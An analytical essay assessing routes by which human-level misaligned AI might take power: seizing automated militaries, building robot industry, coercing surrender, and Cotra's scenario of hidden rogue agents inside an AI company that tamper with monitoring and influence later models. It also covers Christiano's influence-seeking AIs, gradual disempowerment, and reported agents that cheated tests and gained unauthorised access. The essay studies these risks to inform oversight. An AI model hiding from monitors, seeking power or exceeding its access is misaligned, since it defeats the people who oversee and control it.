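Aum Shinrikyo had to gather weapons, scientists and willing killers in secret. Armies already have all three, and they are giving more of their work to AI. In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, Omar Khursheed and Alex Turner argue that militaries are handing AI the force it would otherwise have to seize. If they are right, a misaligned AI could wait until it was running existing weapons, without needing better ones than everyone else.

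Jake Steckler, who commanded a US Army company with attack helicopters, thinks that stories of this kind underestimate the difficulty. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he agrees that AI agents escaping and hacking companies are a serious concern, but he doubts that they are a step towards AI overthrowing governments by force. He says an AI that tried this would have to combine some of the following:

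- taking over the weapons that militaries already have
- building its own weapons
- persuading or frightening militaries into not fighting

### Taking over existing weapons

To turn an army's weapons against it, an AI would need weapons that work without a crew, control over enough of them at once, and a way to keep them supplied while the rest of the army attacked them. Steckler thinks it would fail at the start, because people operate most American military equipment, keep it physically secure and don't connect it to the internet. His own company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

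He also stresses that the military is scattered, with over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. The troop figure is right if it includes the reserves, but most of those troops serve inside the United States. The base figure comes from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours closing many of the bases. The Congressional Research Service, using stricter criteria, counted at least 128 in 2024. His argument holds even with the lower figure, because 128 bases abroad and hundreds more at home would be very hard to seize at once.

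An AI could gradually ground military aircraft it couldn't control by disrupting the computer networks the army uses to order fuel and spare parts. An Apache helicopter, for example, can fly for only about two and a half hours before it needs more fuel. Grounding them would take time because units keep stocks and can fall back on paper and radio. The AI's own data centres would also need supplies.

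Steckler's other main argument is that the military changes very slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it almost 40 years later. The system that controls American nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019, three years after government auditors complained about them.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives more recent evidence. It lists eight barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Its best example is Replicator, a programme through which the U.S. military promised in 2023 to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only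 hundreds of drones, most of them a model that cost about $100,000 each.

Other sources support Steckler's essay, although this paper is not an independent check on it. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* also found that Replicator was behind on what the Pentagon had promised, although the defence secretary had told Congress that the programme was making "enormous strides". An article in War on the Rocks says the Pentagon has recently removed many obstacles to AI, but still lacks the staff, policies and infrastructure to use it widely.

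The same military can move fast when a job is simple or urgent. The maker of the LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, won a contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat within a year. Ukraine has cut its approval process for uncrewed weapons from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler's evidence is mostly about the United States, but an AI would have the best chance of taking over whichever army automated first.

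Software spreads even faster. Steckler's Carnegie paper cites an official who said that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. In the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so its planners normally had more than 17 seconds per target. But Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula* summarizes a Bloomberg report that they were racing to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours, when missiles hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Bloomberg named over-reliance on Maven as a major factor, along with outdated intelligence. If people approve targets without time to check them, an AI that chooses the targets already has some control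 over the weapons, even if every pilot is human.

#### How much the weapons do by themselves

Weapons that pick their own targets already exist. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles once an operator turns on its algorithm. In 2026 the New York Times reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had decided to attack a petrol station and the drone only had to find the gas tanks.

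Such a weapon has no wider aims and could not join a conspiracy, so a misaligned AI would have to gain control of it through something else, such as the software that plans its missions. For now, a human pilot is usually an obstacle to this. According to the Carnegie paper, AI guidance that costs $300 per drone has helped raise the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, but every uncrewed system still needs at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

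The number of drones each pilot controls may matter more than whether there is a pilot at all. *Strategic Initiatives*, a blog that summarizes a New York Times report, describes a Ukrainian app that lets one operator launch and direct dozens of drones. If each pilot controlled 50 drones instead of one, a thousand drones would need 20 pilots rather than a thousand, leaving far fewer people who might notice something wrong and refuse to continue. The technology is still immature, and the head of one Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

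Khursheed and Turner's best reply to Steckler is that many people in the military want to hand over more control to AI. Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, an article for the Army War College, argued for developing AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They thought moral objections had rarely prevented terrible weapons. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to drop the restrictions that kept Claude from running fully autonomous weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal from military systems. Shapshak (2026), in *Should AI be able to give a kill order?*, quotes Amodei's objection that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough". That objection would no longer apply if the systems became more reliable, and a misaligned AI waiting for a chance to take over would seem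 very reliable.

The Pentagon has also become less able to detect such an AI. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its testing office by almost 74%. Steckler expects a major war with a country like China to lower most of his eight barriers, though he thinks factories and training would still take time.

Even an AI that controlled a country's whole arsenal would have to use it to make people obey. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that air power failed against Iran despite AI's help. If 13,000 strikes did not get the United States what it wanted, an AI that seized the same aircraft would probably have similar trouble with a population that refused to give in.

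### Building new weapons

A human-level AI could do a lot of weapons research, because engineers do most design work on computers. Testing is slower. Steckler's Carnegie paper gives the example of THAAD, an American missile-defence system. The government awarded the contract in 1992, tests began in 1995, and after years of failures the army received its first system in 2008. A million AI engineers might have found some of the faults sooner, but people would still have had to launch missiles to see whether they hit their targets.

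Cheap drones need much less testing. The LUCAS was quick to develop partly because its maker copied an Iranian design, and an AI could do the same. The AI could also accept failures that a peacetime military would not. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year. An AI buying that many at $1,000 each, a high price for the simplest ones, would spend $3.3 billion a year. The 37,000 hidden copies in the earlier hypothetical example would earn less than half of that before paying for their servers. Ukraine's drones, together with its soldiers and artillery, have only held back one army, and conquering the world would take more than that.

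The money would not be enough without parts. Soren Monroe-Anderson, who runs the drone company Neros, says in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley's $4bn gamble on defence manufacturing* that "the supply chain is the hard part". The United States depends on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals, and one manufacturer says that building drones in the United States without Chinese components is "literally 100 times more expensive".

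The AI could get people to build the weapons through a front company. The company would not have to be large, since SpektreWorks, which makes the LUCAS drone, may have as few as fifteen employees. But SpektreWorks sells its drones to the military. If a company kept thousands of armed drones for itself, its suppliers, staff and neighbours might ask why, and it would need an explanation.

Larger factories still need many people. Anduril, an American weapons company, told Congress that autonomous weapons are much easier to mass-produce than traditional ones, a claim it also uses to sell them. Janes reports that the company designed its Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio to expand or move production lines quickly. The plant will still employ 6,000 people, according to The Post Millennial's *War Sec praises AI autonomous weapons as the future of warfare*.

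### Robots that build robots

To do without people altogether, an AI would need machines to mine metal, make parts, generate electricity and repair other machines. Carl Shulman, who also proposed the rule about when an AI would attack, has argued in interviews that such an industry could grow very fast. AI would do the work of engineers and managers, and human workers could follow its instructions until robots replaced them. Car factories could switch to making robots, which would build more factories and robots, and the number of robots might double in a year or less.

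The car industry is big enough to build a robot army, since it makes about 90 million vehicles a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, they weigh as much as roughly 2 billion 70-kilogram robots.

Robot production is tiny by comparison. Companies installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, but most are mechanical arms that repeat a narrow task in one place. Manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If that number doubled every year, annual production would not pass 100 million until 2038. Converting existing factories could speed this up, but it would still take time. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, with full government support, and did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944.

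How fast robots could multiply depends a lot on how well they work. Suppose that making one robot takes 3,000 hours of human labour, including its share of the mining and the parts. A robot can work 6,000 hours a year and lasts five years. If it is *p* times as productive as a person, it makes 2*p* new robots a year, while a fifth of the existing ones wear out. The number of robots then grows at an annual rate of 2*p* − 0.2, and the time it takes to double, in years, is

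0.69 ÷ (2*p* − 0.2).

| Robot's productivity compared with a person's | New robots per robot per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | About 5 months |
| 50% | 1 | About 10 months |
| 25% | 0.5 | About 2.3 years |
| 10% | 0.2 | Never doubles |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the months or years robots would spend building factories before those factories produced anything. But it shows that Shulman's estimate is reasonable for robots about as productive as human workers, and far too fast for clumsy ones. At 10% of human productivity, the robots would wear out as quickly as they could build replacements.

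Current robots seem closer to the bottom of the table for most physical work. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a company's own video of its humanoid robot "gingerly" loading a mortar. Waymo's driverless cars still get help from remote human operators in difficult situations, even in cities where the company has tested them for years. Human-level AI in Karnofsky's sense can do what a person can do at a computer, so it might design a better robot hand, but it would not automatically know how to use one.

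Repairs need the widest range of skills. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones break after about twenty launches. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into an engine's air intake. A human crew would clean out the remains and check for damage, but an uncrewed ship has no obvious way to do this.

#### Chips, electricity and secrecy

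The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI might get such an industry without being superintelligent. The AI would take power in one country through human puppets, build a robotic economy there, and then attack the other countries. According to the post, chip factories are the main difficulty, and the construction might take around a year.

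It gives no calculation for its one-year figure, which looks much too short. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's most experienced chipmaker, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. It also bought its most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only one able to make them. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. A robotic economy in one country would have to reproduce this whole supply chain or keep buying from abroad.

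However, the AI could keep running for some time without a chip factory, as long as it did not need to expand. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace any, it would still have 59% of its original chips after five years.

Electricity for the robots is a smaller problem. If each used 500 watts, 100 million of them would need 50 gigawatts, or about 1.5% of the world's average electricity use. Maintaining the power stations is harder, because a failure there would stop the robots that were supposed to repair it.

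An industry this large would also be very hard to hide. The LessWrong post says an AI that built ordinary robots would risk attack before it had finished, and suggests building underground. But it also says the robotic economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, which nobody could keep secret.

If people built the robots because they were profitable, secrecy would be unnecessary. Governments would see the factories and welcome them, much as they welcome Arsenal-1. Khursheed and Turner's point about weapons applies here too, since the AI would only have to wait. But it would depend on people for many years, and they could change their minds in that time.

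An AI that only wanted to rule would not have to replace human workers. The LessWrong post accepts that an AI could dominate the world without robots by enslaving people. After 1940, Germany got large amounts of weapons and equipment from factories in the countries it occupied, but it had already beaten those countries' armies.

### Getting armies not to fight

An AI would not have to defeat an army whose leaders had ordered it to stop fighting. In August 1945, Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on the radio, and several million soldiers laid down their arms. To get the same result, an AI would have to control or frighten a leader with enough authority to order a surrender. The order would then have to reach the troops, and they would have to obey it.

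Some Japanese officers occupied the palace in 1945 to stop the broadcast of Hirohito's surrender order, but they failed. Soldiers do sometimes disobey, as an elite unit did when it refused to storm the Russian parliament during the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991. An order to surrender to an AI would probably meet much more resistance than Hirohito's, because soldiers would suspect that the AI had faked the order or forced someone to give it. Hirohito's soldiers also had good reasons to believe the war was over, because Japan had already lost most of its navy and atomic bombs had destroyed two of its cities.

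Steckler's example of a threat is an AI that controls something as powerful as the American nuclear arsenal. The LessWrong post on robotic infrastructure considers this unlikely unless the AI has already taken over the government, because the people in charge of nuclear weapons are very cautious and afraid of hackers. Slow procurement may also help by keeping old hardware in use, such as floppy disks stored in locked rooms, which an AI can't reach over the internet.

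If an AI got hold of a serious weapon, it and humanity would each have to decide how much they could threaten the other. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, asks whether the theory of nuclear deterrence applies to AI. Deterrence requires the ability to hurt the other side, and the essay notes that it works much less well on terrorist groups than on states. Hidden copies of an AI would be similarly hard to deter, because people would not know where to strike back. An AI with a headquarters and factories would be more powerful, but like a state, it would also have more to lose.

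An AI might also influence an army's actions by controlling what its commanders believe. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, relays a CNN report that an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely claimed a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were apparently already in the air when human intelligence staff found the mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry pays more attention to imaginary disasters than to this one.

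The AI's error in that case was unintentional, and it nearly caused a fight rather than preventing one. But a misaligned AI that wrote intelligence reports could mislead commanders on purpose, sending forces to the wrong place or setting two armies against each other. It could not do so often, because commanders would trust its reports less after each false one they caught.

All of these methods work on one chain of command at a time. The Japanese emperor could not order American soldiers to stop fighting, and an American president has no authority over the Chinese army. The LessWrong post similarly argues that an AI might advise a dictator in one country and help a puppet win an election in another, but that doing both at once would be difficult.

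### What time would change

Steckler argues that these obstacles would take a long time to overcome, and that people would become more aware of the danger in the meantime. But militaries will also use that time to buy more autonomous weapons. Through its SkyFoundry project, the US Army aims to produce and buy millions of drones within two to three years, though Steckler expects that people will still have to operate most of the cheap ones.

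| Obstacle | Will it fade with time? |
|---|---|
| Weapons need human crews | Partly, but militaries would have to choose to give up the crews |
| Militaries buy new technology slowly | Yes, and much faster in a major war |
| Robots are clumsy | Probably, if research continues |
| Parts and chips come from many countries | Slowly, because new factories take years |
| Weapons need physical tests | No, though cheap weapons need fewer |
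| Large factories are visible | No, but this won't matter if people want them |
| The world has many separate armies | No, unless they come to rely on the same AI |

A superintelligence might get around the last four by inventing a new technology, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves. AI at human level would have to use ordinary factories and wait for ordinary tests, or rely on armies that people had already automated.

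That makes the first obstacle in the table unusually important, because people can decide to keep it. If someone has to switch a drone on by hand, an AI can't launch it, however many networks it has broken into. But a commander who faces a faster enemy has a strong reason to remove that step. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which proposes certifying military AI before the government buys it, warns that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service.

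## Gaining power through the AI company and through dependence

Armies buy much of their AI from a few companies, so an AI that controlled one of those companies might gain influence over weapons without attacking anyone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks this kind of route is the most likely to end in a full takeover. She described it in an essay in August 2026, which the newsletter Platformer quotes, and in more detail in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. It has four steps:

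1. AI agents set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, so that copies keep running on its computers without the staff knowing.
2. The hidden agents influence later models, either by telling them to join the group or by altering the data the company trains them on.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until the group effectively controls the company and the development of future AI.
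4. Governments and armies come to depend on the company's AI, which lets the group seize power by force.

Cotra thinks the leading agents will probably be able to set up the rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, unless AI companies greatly improve their security. Agents with this ability might not use it, or might try and get caught. She calls the rest of the sequence plausible but gives no dates or probabilities for it.

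Cotra also wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with earlier cases in which AIs had cheated on tests, and she was struck by how much more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive the agents had become. She thinks another jump of the same size could give agents a strong motive to keep a hidden deployment going. Nobody has a scale for measuring such jumps, so the 50% is an informed impression of how far AIs have moved towards takeover, not the probability that one will happen.

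### A hidden group inside the company

A person at OpenAI launched each of the July agents with a task and a limited computing budget, and the agents could not start new agents themselves. Cotra thinks they probably would have if they had found a way. New agents with no test to pass could have spent all their time working out how to cheat, so the initial motive for a rogue deployment could be as modest as getting a better score.

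It is less clear why the group would continue once the test was over. Cotra suggests that its aims would evolve and that it could end up mainly trying to keep itself going and make itself smarter. This is possible, since only a group that kept itself going would still exist months later. But the July agents worked together for only a few days, and there is no public example of a group of agents whose goals changed in this way.

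To stay hidden, the agents would have to interfere with the records and monitoring software that staff use to see what is running.

Cotra imagines a group of 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents. At Epoch AI's rate of about 15 digital workers per chip, 10,000 agents would need roughly 700 chips, about 0.14% of the chips OpenAI was thought to use for running its models. If each agent needed a whole chip, the share would be about 2%. A company that tracked exactly what its chips were doing would have a good chance of noticing either amount.

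Karnofsky's AIs have to rent, hide or defend a headquarters. Agents inside an AI company could instead use the chips, electricity and repair staff the company already has, so they would not have to earn money or break into other computers. But the company could still switch them off as soon as it found them.

OpenAI did find some of the agents. Those that gained administrator access to its systems on 19 July were so conspicuous that the security team noticed and quickly shut them down. Cotra thinks they were careless because they had been worrying about an automated scorer, and that they might have been much harder to notice if they had expected people to check on them. Outsiders can't test this without access to the model. Removing agents can also take a lot of work. Hugging Face reported that the agents' programs restarted themselves across 11 machines, and it had to wipe and rebuild one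 of its main clusters.

People have kept similar footholds for years with ordinary human abilities. Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union while working for British intelligence from 1940 to 1951, and for part of that time he ran the section responsible for countering Soviet spies. He did great damage but never controlled the service, let alone the government. Unlike Cotra's agents, he could not copy himself or influence how the service trained its next generation of officers.

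### Where the route needs better AI

In Cotra's scenario, agents about as capable as those of 2026, or slightly more so, could set up the rogue deployment. The later steps depend on newer models, which make the group harder to find and do the company's work so well that the company hands it over. She expects AI companies to soon produce systems more intelligent than any human. Her scenario therefore supports the claim that human-level AI could begin a takeover, but not that it could finish one.

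If AI stayed at human level, the group would probably have to stay hidden for much longer. If the staff had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, it would have a 74% chance of staying hidden for six months, a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years and a 5% chance of staying hidden for five.

Cotra agrees that more time would give people more chances to notice, but she doubts that a takeover lasting twice as long would necessarily fail. Her doubt is reasonable if the group gets better at hiding. If the monthly chance of discovery started at 5% and halved every six months, the group would have about a 54% chance of never being found. But the staff would be improving their monitoring too, and copies that stayed at human level might not keep ahead of them.

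The company would also need a reason to hand its work to AIs that were no better than its employees. Lower cost might be enough, since businesses often replace workers with machines that do the job equally well for less. A group of human-level AIs could gain control of a company this way. To gain power beyond the company, the group would need armies and governments to have already given AI the power to act on its own. Militaries have been slow to adopt AI, which suggests that this could take many years.

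### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies hand over work to AI faster than armies do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

The figure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Mint explains. Work that Claude "leads" is one level below full autonomy: Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, but more than 90% was at this level or the one below it, where AI may do large parts of a task under close human direction.

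Claude also did much of the measuring. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that one Claude agent searched the company's messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research activities, another investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution. If Claude tends to overrate AI's work, the 26% figure is too high. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI is risky and that companies have no standard method for measuring AI's contribution.

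METR published an outside assessment on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers this share very uncertain.

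These two numbers give a rough measure of how much Anthropic depends on AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace, a little more than a third slower than it does now. A company could survive that slowdown, especially if its rivals also had to give up AI.

Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimates may be too high, or other delays, such as waiting for experiments, may slow the research.

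Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers of METR's findings have to trust its judgement more than usual. The measure of progress also favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. METR is Cotra's employer, but its findings are less alarming than her scenario in one respect, because people at Anthropic still control the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

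According to the report, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A group that stayed hidden for those four months would have had three chances to influence a new model. If Anthropic discovered the group afterwards, it would have to decide whether it could still trust any of the three models.

#### Why checking is the next job to go

As Claude writes more code, checking it has become the slowest part of the work at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of human review. Even if AI reduced the other 80 hours to zero, the project would go only five times as fast, and the company could speed it up further only by reducing the review time.

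Commercial pressure is therefore greatest on the task that lets people catch a misaligned AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks it may be heading for a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would be responsible for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now, and would have to leave nearly all the checking to AI. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack already had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol in this way.

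### Losing control without a takeover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how people might lose control even if no group of AIs was hiding from them. He thought this was more realistic than a malicious AI suddenly overpowering everyone.

The first half of Christiano's story is about goals that are easy to measure. A city may want less crime, but it can only count reported crime. Suppose better policing would reduce reports by 10% and making crimes harder to report would reduce them by 30%. An AI that tries thousands of strategies and keeps whatever lowers the number most will choose the second. People can notice this and choose a better measure. Christiano thinks this will work for a while, but that society will eventually become too complicated for people to correct without AI, and the AI they use will also pursue something measurable.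 Companies would report large profits and citizens would say they felt safe, but human intentions would have less and less influence on what happened.

In the second half, some AIs want influence for its own sake. Training rewards AIs that perform well, and performing well is a good way to gain influence, so training may not remove them. They behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Eventually society depends on so many of them that it could not recover if they all failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. Such a collapse could also happen without visible destruction, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

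These AIs would not have to agree on a plan, because each would have the same reason to behave while people could still replace it, and the same reason to stop behaving once people no longer could. Similarly, in a bank run, thousands of customers withdraw their money on the same day without conspiring, because each sees the others doing it.

Jan Kulveit, who had questioned whether AIs would trust each other enough to conspire, later co-wrote an account of how people could lose power even if AIs neither conspire nor want power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens. People would still have votes and legal rights, but much less bargaining power.

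Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison. A government that can pay its soldiers with oil money needs less from its citizens, and many such governments are dictatorships. Norway is an exception: it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. So strong institutions can protect people even when the state depends less on their taxes, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country.

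#### How competition takes decisions away from people

Suppose a company makes a product for $100, including $10 for people who check the AI's decisions. A rival drops the checks, makes the same product for $90 and sells it for $97. If the first company matches that price, it loses $3 on every sale. Even if the managers of both companies believe the checks are important, the first company will find it very hard to keep paying for them.

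This reasoning also applies to states, if a government that waits for human decisions loses trade or wars to one that doesn't. The reasoning assumes that removing people saves money. If unchecked AI makes expensive mistakes, or customers will pay more for human review, a company that keeps human reviewers may outcompete its rivals.

### Would this be disempowerment by misaligned AI?

A gradual loss of control counts as disempowerment if people can't reverse it. Whether misaligned AI would be responsible depends on the account:

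| Account | Do the AIs seek power? | Must they coordinate? | Ability needed | Is misaligned AI responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's route | Yes, perhaps at first only to pass tests | Yes | Above human level by the end | Yes |
| Christiano's measurable goals | Not necessarily | No | Better than people at steering a complex society | Partly, because the AIs pursue the measure instead of what people wanted |
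| Christiano's influence-seekers | Yes | No | Enough to outwit whoever checks them | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | About human level, if it is cheap enough | No, if each AI does what its owner wants |

The last row is the strongest argument that AI could disempower humanity without superintelligence, because an AI only has to be cheaper than a person to take that person's job. But it doesn't show that human-level AI could defeat humanity if it tried, since the AIs in this scenario aren't trying to. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* also makes this distinction, saying that people could lose control even if developers prevented AI from seeking power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent or event causes it.

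Dependence matters for the human-level argument mainly because it would make a deliberate takeover easier. AIs that could never defeat an army might not need to if the army could no longer operate without them. They would also have less to fear from being discovered, because shutting them all down would do people too much harm.

### Pauses, resistance and alternatives

People can still stop AI systems, as they did several times in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September and said it would resume only once confident that it had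 further safeguards.

These pauses are good evidence that companies can still stop despite competition, since both companies accepted delays while racing each other. However, they were responding to incidents they knew about. A company with a hidden rogue deployment would not know it had a reason to pause, and stopping a training run would not remove agents already running elsewhere.

Going back to an older model would work only if the company knew when the trouble had started. The longer it waited, the more of its work it would have to repeat. Pausing the AI would also become harder as people lost the ability to do the work themselves. A company that would work a third slower without AI can pause it for a month, but one whose payroll, security and customer service run on AI might have to close.

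In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that the gradual accounts leave out resistance, since Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce each other but hardly any that counteract them. He expects people to organize against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and some trends to reverse. He compares AI to an open door that people must still decide to walk through.

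Jedlička's criticism is weaker against Christiano, who did expect popular movements for reform but thought they would be poorly directed. Jedlička himself thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, and Christiano names conflict as one possible trigger for a collapse.

Slow adoption would protect people more reliably, because it gives them time to find out what goes wrong. It offers the least protection inside AI companies, where the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. It offers more in armies and government offices, the institutions that matter in the last part of Cotra's route.

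#### Can a state keep an alternative?

A government can refuse to rely on a single AI company, or keep enough trained people to manage without AI. In 2015, the US Naval Academy started teaching navigation by the stars again, nearly a decade after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Keeping thousands of officials in practice at jobs that AI normally did would cost far more than those few hours of lessons.

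Buying from several companies would help if their AIs failed in different ways. But Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028, which would leave governments with few choices. Patel hopes independent open models could help monitor the two companies' AIs. Cotra doubts it because she expects those models to be much less capable than the AIs they would monitor.

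Christiano warned that states which slow down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. How quickly depends on how much AI adds to growth. If two countries start out equal and one grows by 5% a year with AI while the other grows by 3% without it, the first will be about 21% larger after ten years. A cautious country could accept that gap. But if AI raised growth to 10%, the first country would be almost twice as large, and the second might feel that it had no choice but to adopt AI too.

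Countries can avoid this problem if they all follow the same rule. Software can do much of the flying on large airliners, but they still carry two pilots because regulators around the world require it, so no airline can save money by dropping one. Anthropic has called for a similar arrangement that would let AI companies in several countries slow down or pause together and check that the others have done so. It argues that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's later call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it.

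## What the routes share and what their number proves

How much a precaution achieves and how likely it is that at least one route succeeds both depend on how the routes are connected. An agreement to pause AI development would work against every route that depends on better AI, while a rule that two people must approve each change to a program works mainly against one route.

| Route | What it needs | Is human-level ability enough? | Strongest evidence | Weakest step |
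|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Many agents and widely shared security flaws | Yes, against single organizations | The attack on Hugging Face | Doing damage faster than people can repair it |
| Copying itself and earning money | A model outside its developer's control, and income or hijacked machines | For copying, yes; for income, unclear | The chain of copies that Air and colleagues ran through four countries | Keeping copies running once people look for them |
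| Recruiting people | Money, a believable identity or an audience | Yes, for small favours | AI's lead over elite debaters | Getting people to take serious risks for months |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Control of physical systems, secrecy and helpers | Unclear | RAND could not rule out extinction by pandemic | Making survivors obey, or carrying on without them |
| Revolt from a headquarters | A huge population of cooperating AIs and a site they can defend | Yes, if Karnofsky is right | Estimates of how many copies the world's chips could run | Getting a site that governments hesitate to attack |
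| Taking over an army | Automated weapons, or leaders who order a surrender | Only after people have automated the army | The speed at which AI now selects targets | Weapons that need human crews |
| Taking over an AI company | Hidden agents, influence over later models, and governments that rely on the company | To begin, but probably not to finish | The July agents' cooperation, and AI's growing share of AI research | Staying hidden until governments depend on the company |
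| Gradual dependence | AI that is cheaper than people, and competition | Yes, if it is cheap enough | The speed at which AI companies hand over work | People failing to resist or turn back |

The evidence is strongest for the routes with the lowest stakes. AI agents have already broken into a company and come close to tricking a volunteer into accepting malware. Nobody has seen an AI command an army against its owners' wishes, and the case that one could consists of trends, historical comparisons and arithmetic.

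### Means and ends

Hacking, earning money and recruiting people do not disempower anyone by themselves. They give an AI computers, funds and helpers, which it must still use to take power from people who want to keep it. A revolt, a captured army, a captured AI company and gradual dependence can each end in disempowerment. Weapons of mass destruction could either disempower humanity directly or support another route, since an AI might use them to kill everyone or only to protect a headquarters.

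The routes that end in disempowerment also overlap. In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents eventually seize power through armies that rely on the company's AI, so an army that kept human crews on its weapons would obstruct both her route and a direct takeover. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario also need weapons.

This affects how much the number of routes proves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has three independent ways to get money and computers, each with a 50% chance of working, and then two independent ways to turn these into lasting power, each with a 5% chance. Its chance of getting money and computers is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Its chance of then turning them into lasting power is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. Its overall chance is the product of the two, about 8.5%.

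A fourth way to get money and computers would raise the total only to 9.1%, while a third way to turn them into lasting power would raise it to 12.5%. Long lists of clever things an AI could do on the internet therefore add little to the estimated risk if the difficult part is turning what it gains into lasting power.

### Conditions that several routes share

Most of the routes need many copies to work together. The July agents cooperated for a few days, but a revolt would require cooperation for much longer. Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* that copies of one model might each want power for themselves, as clones of a ruthless egoist would. AIs with different aims could still make a deal, but each would get a smaller share of whatever they won.

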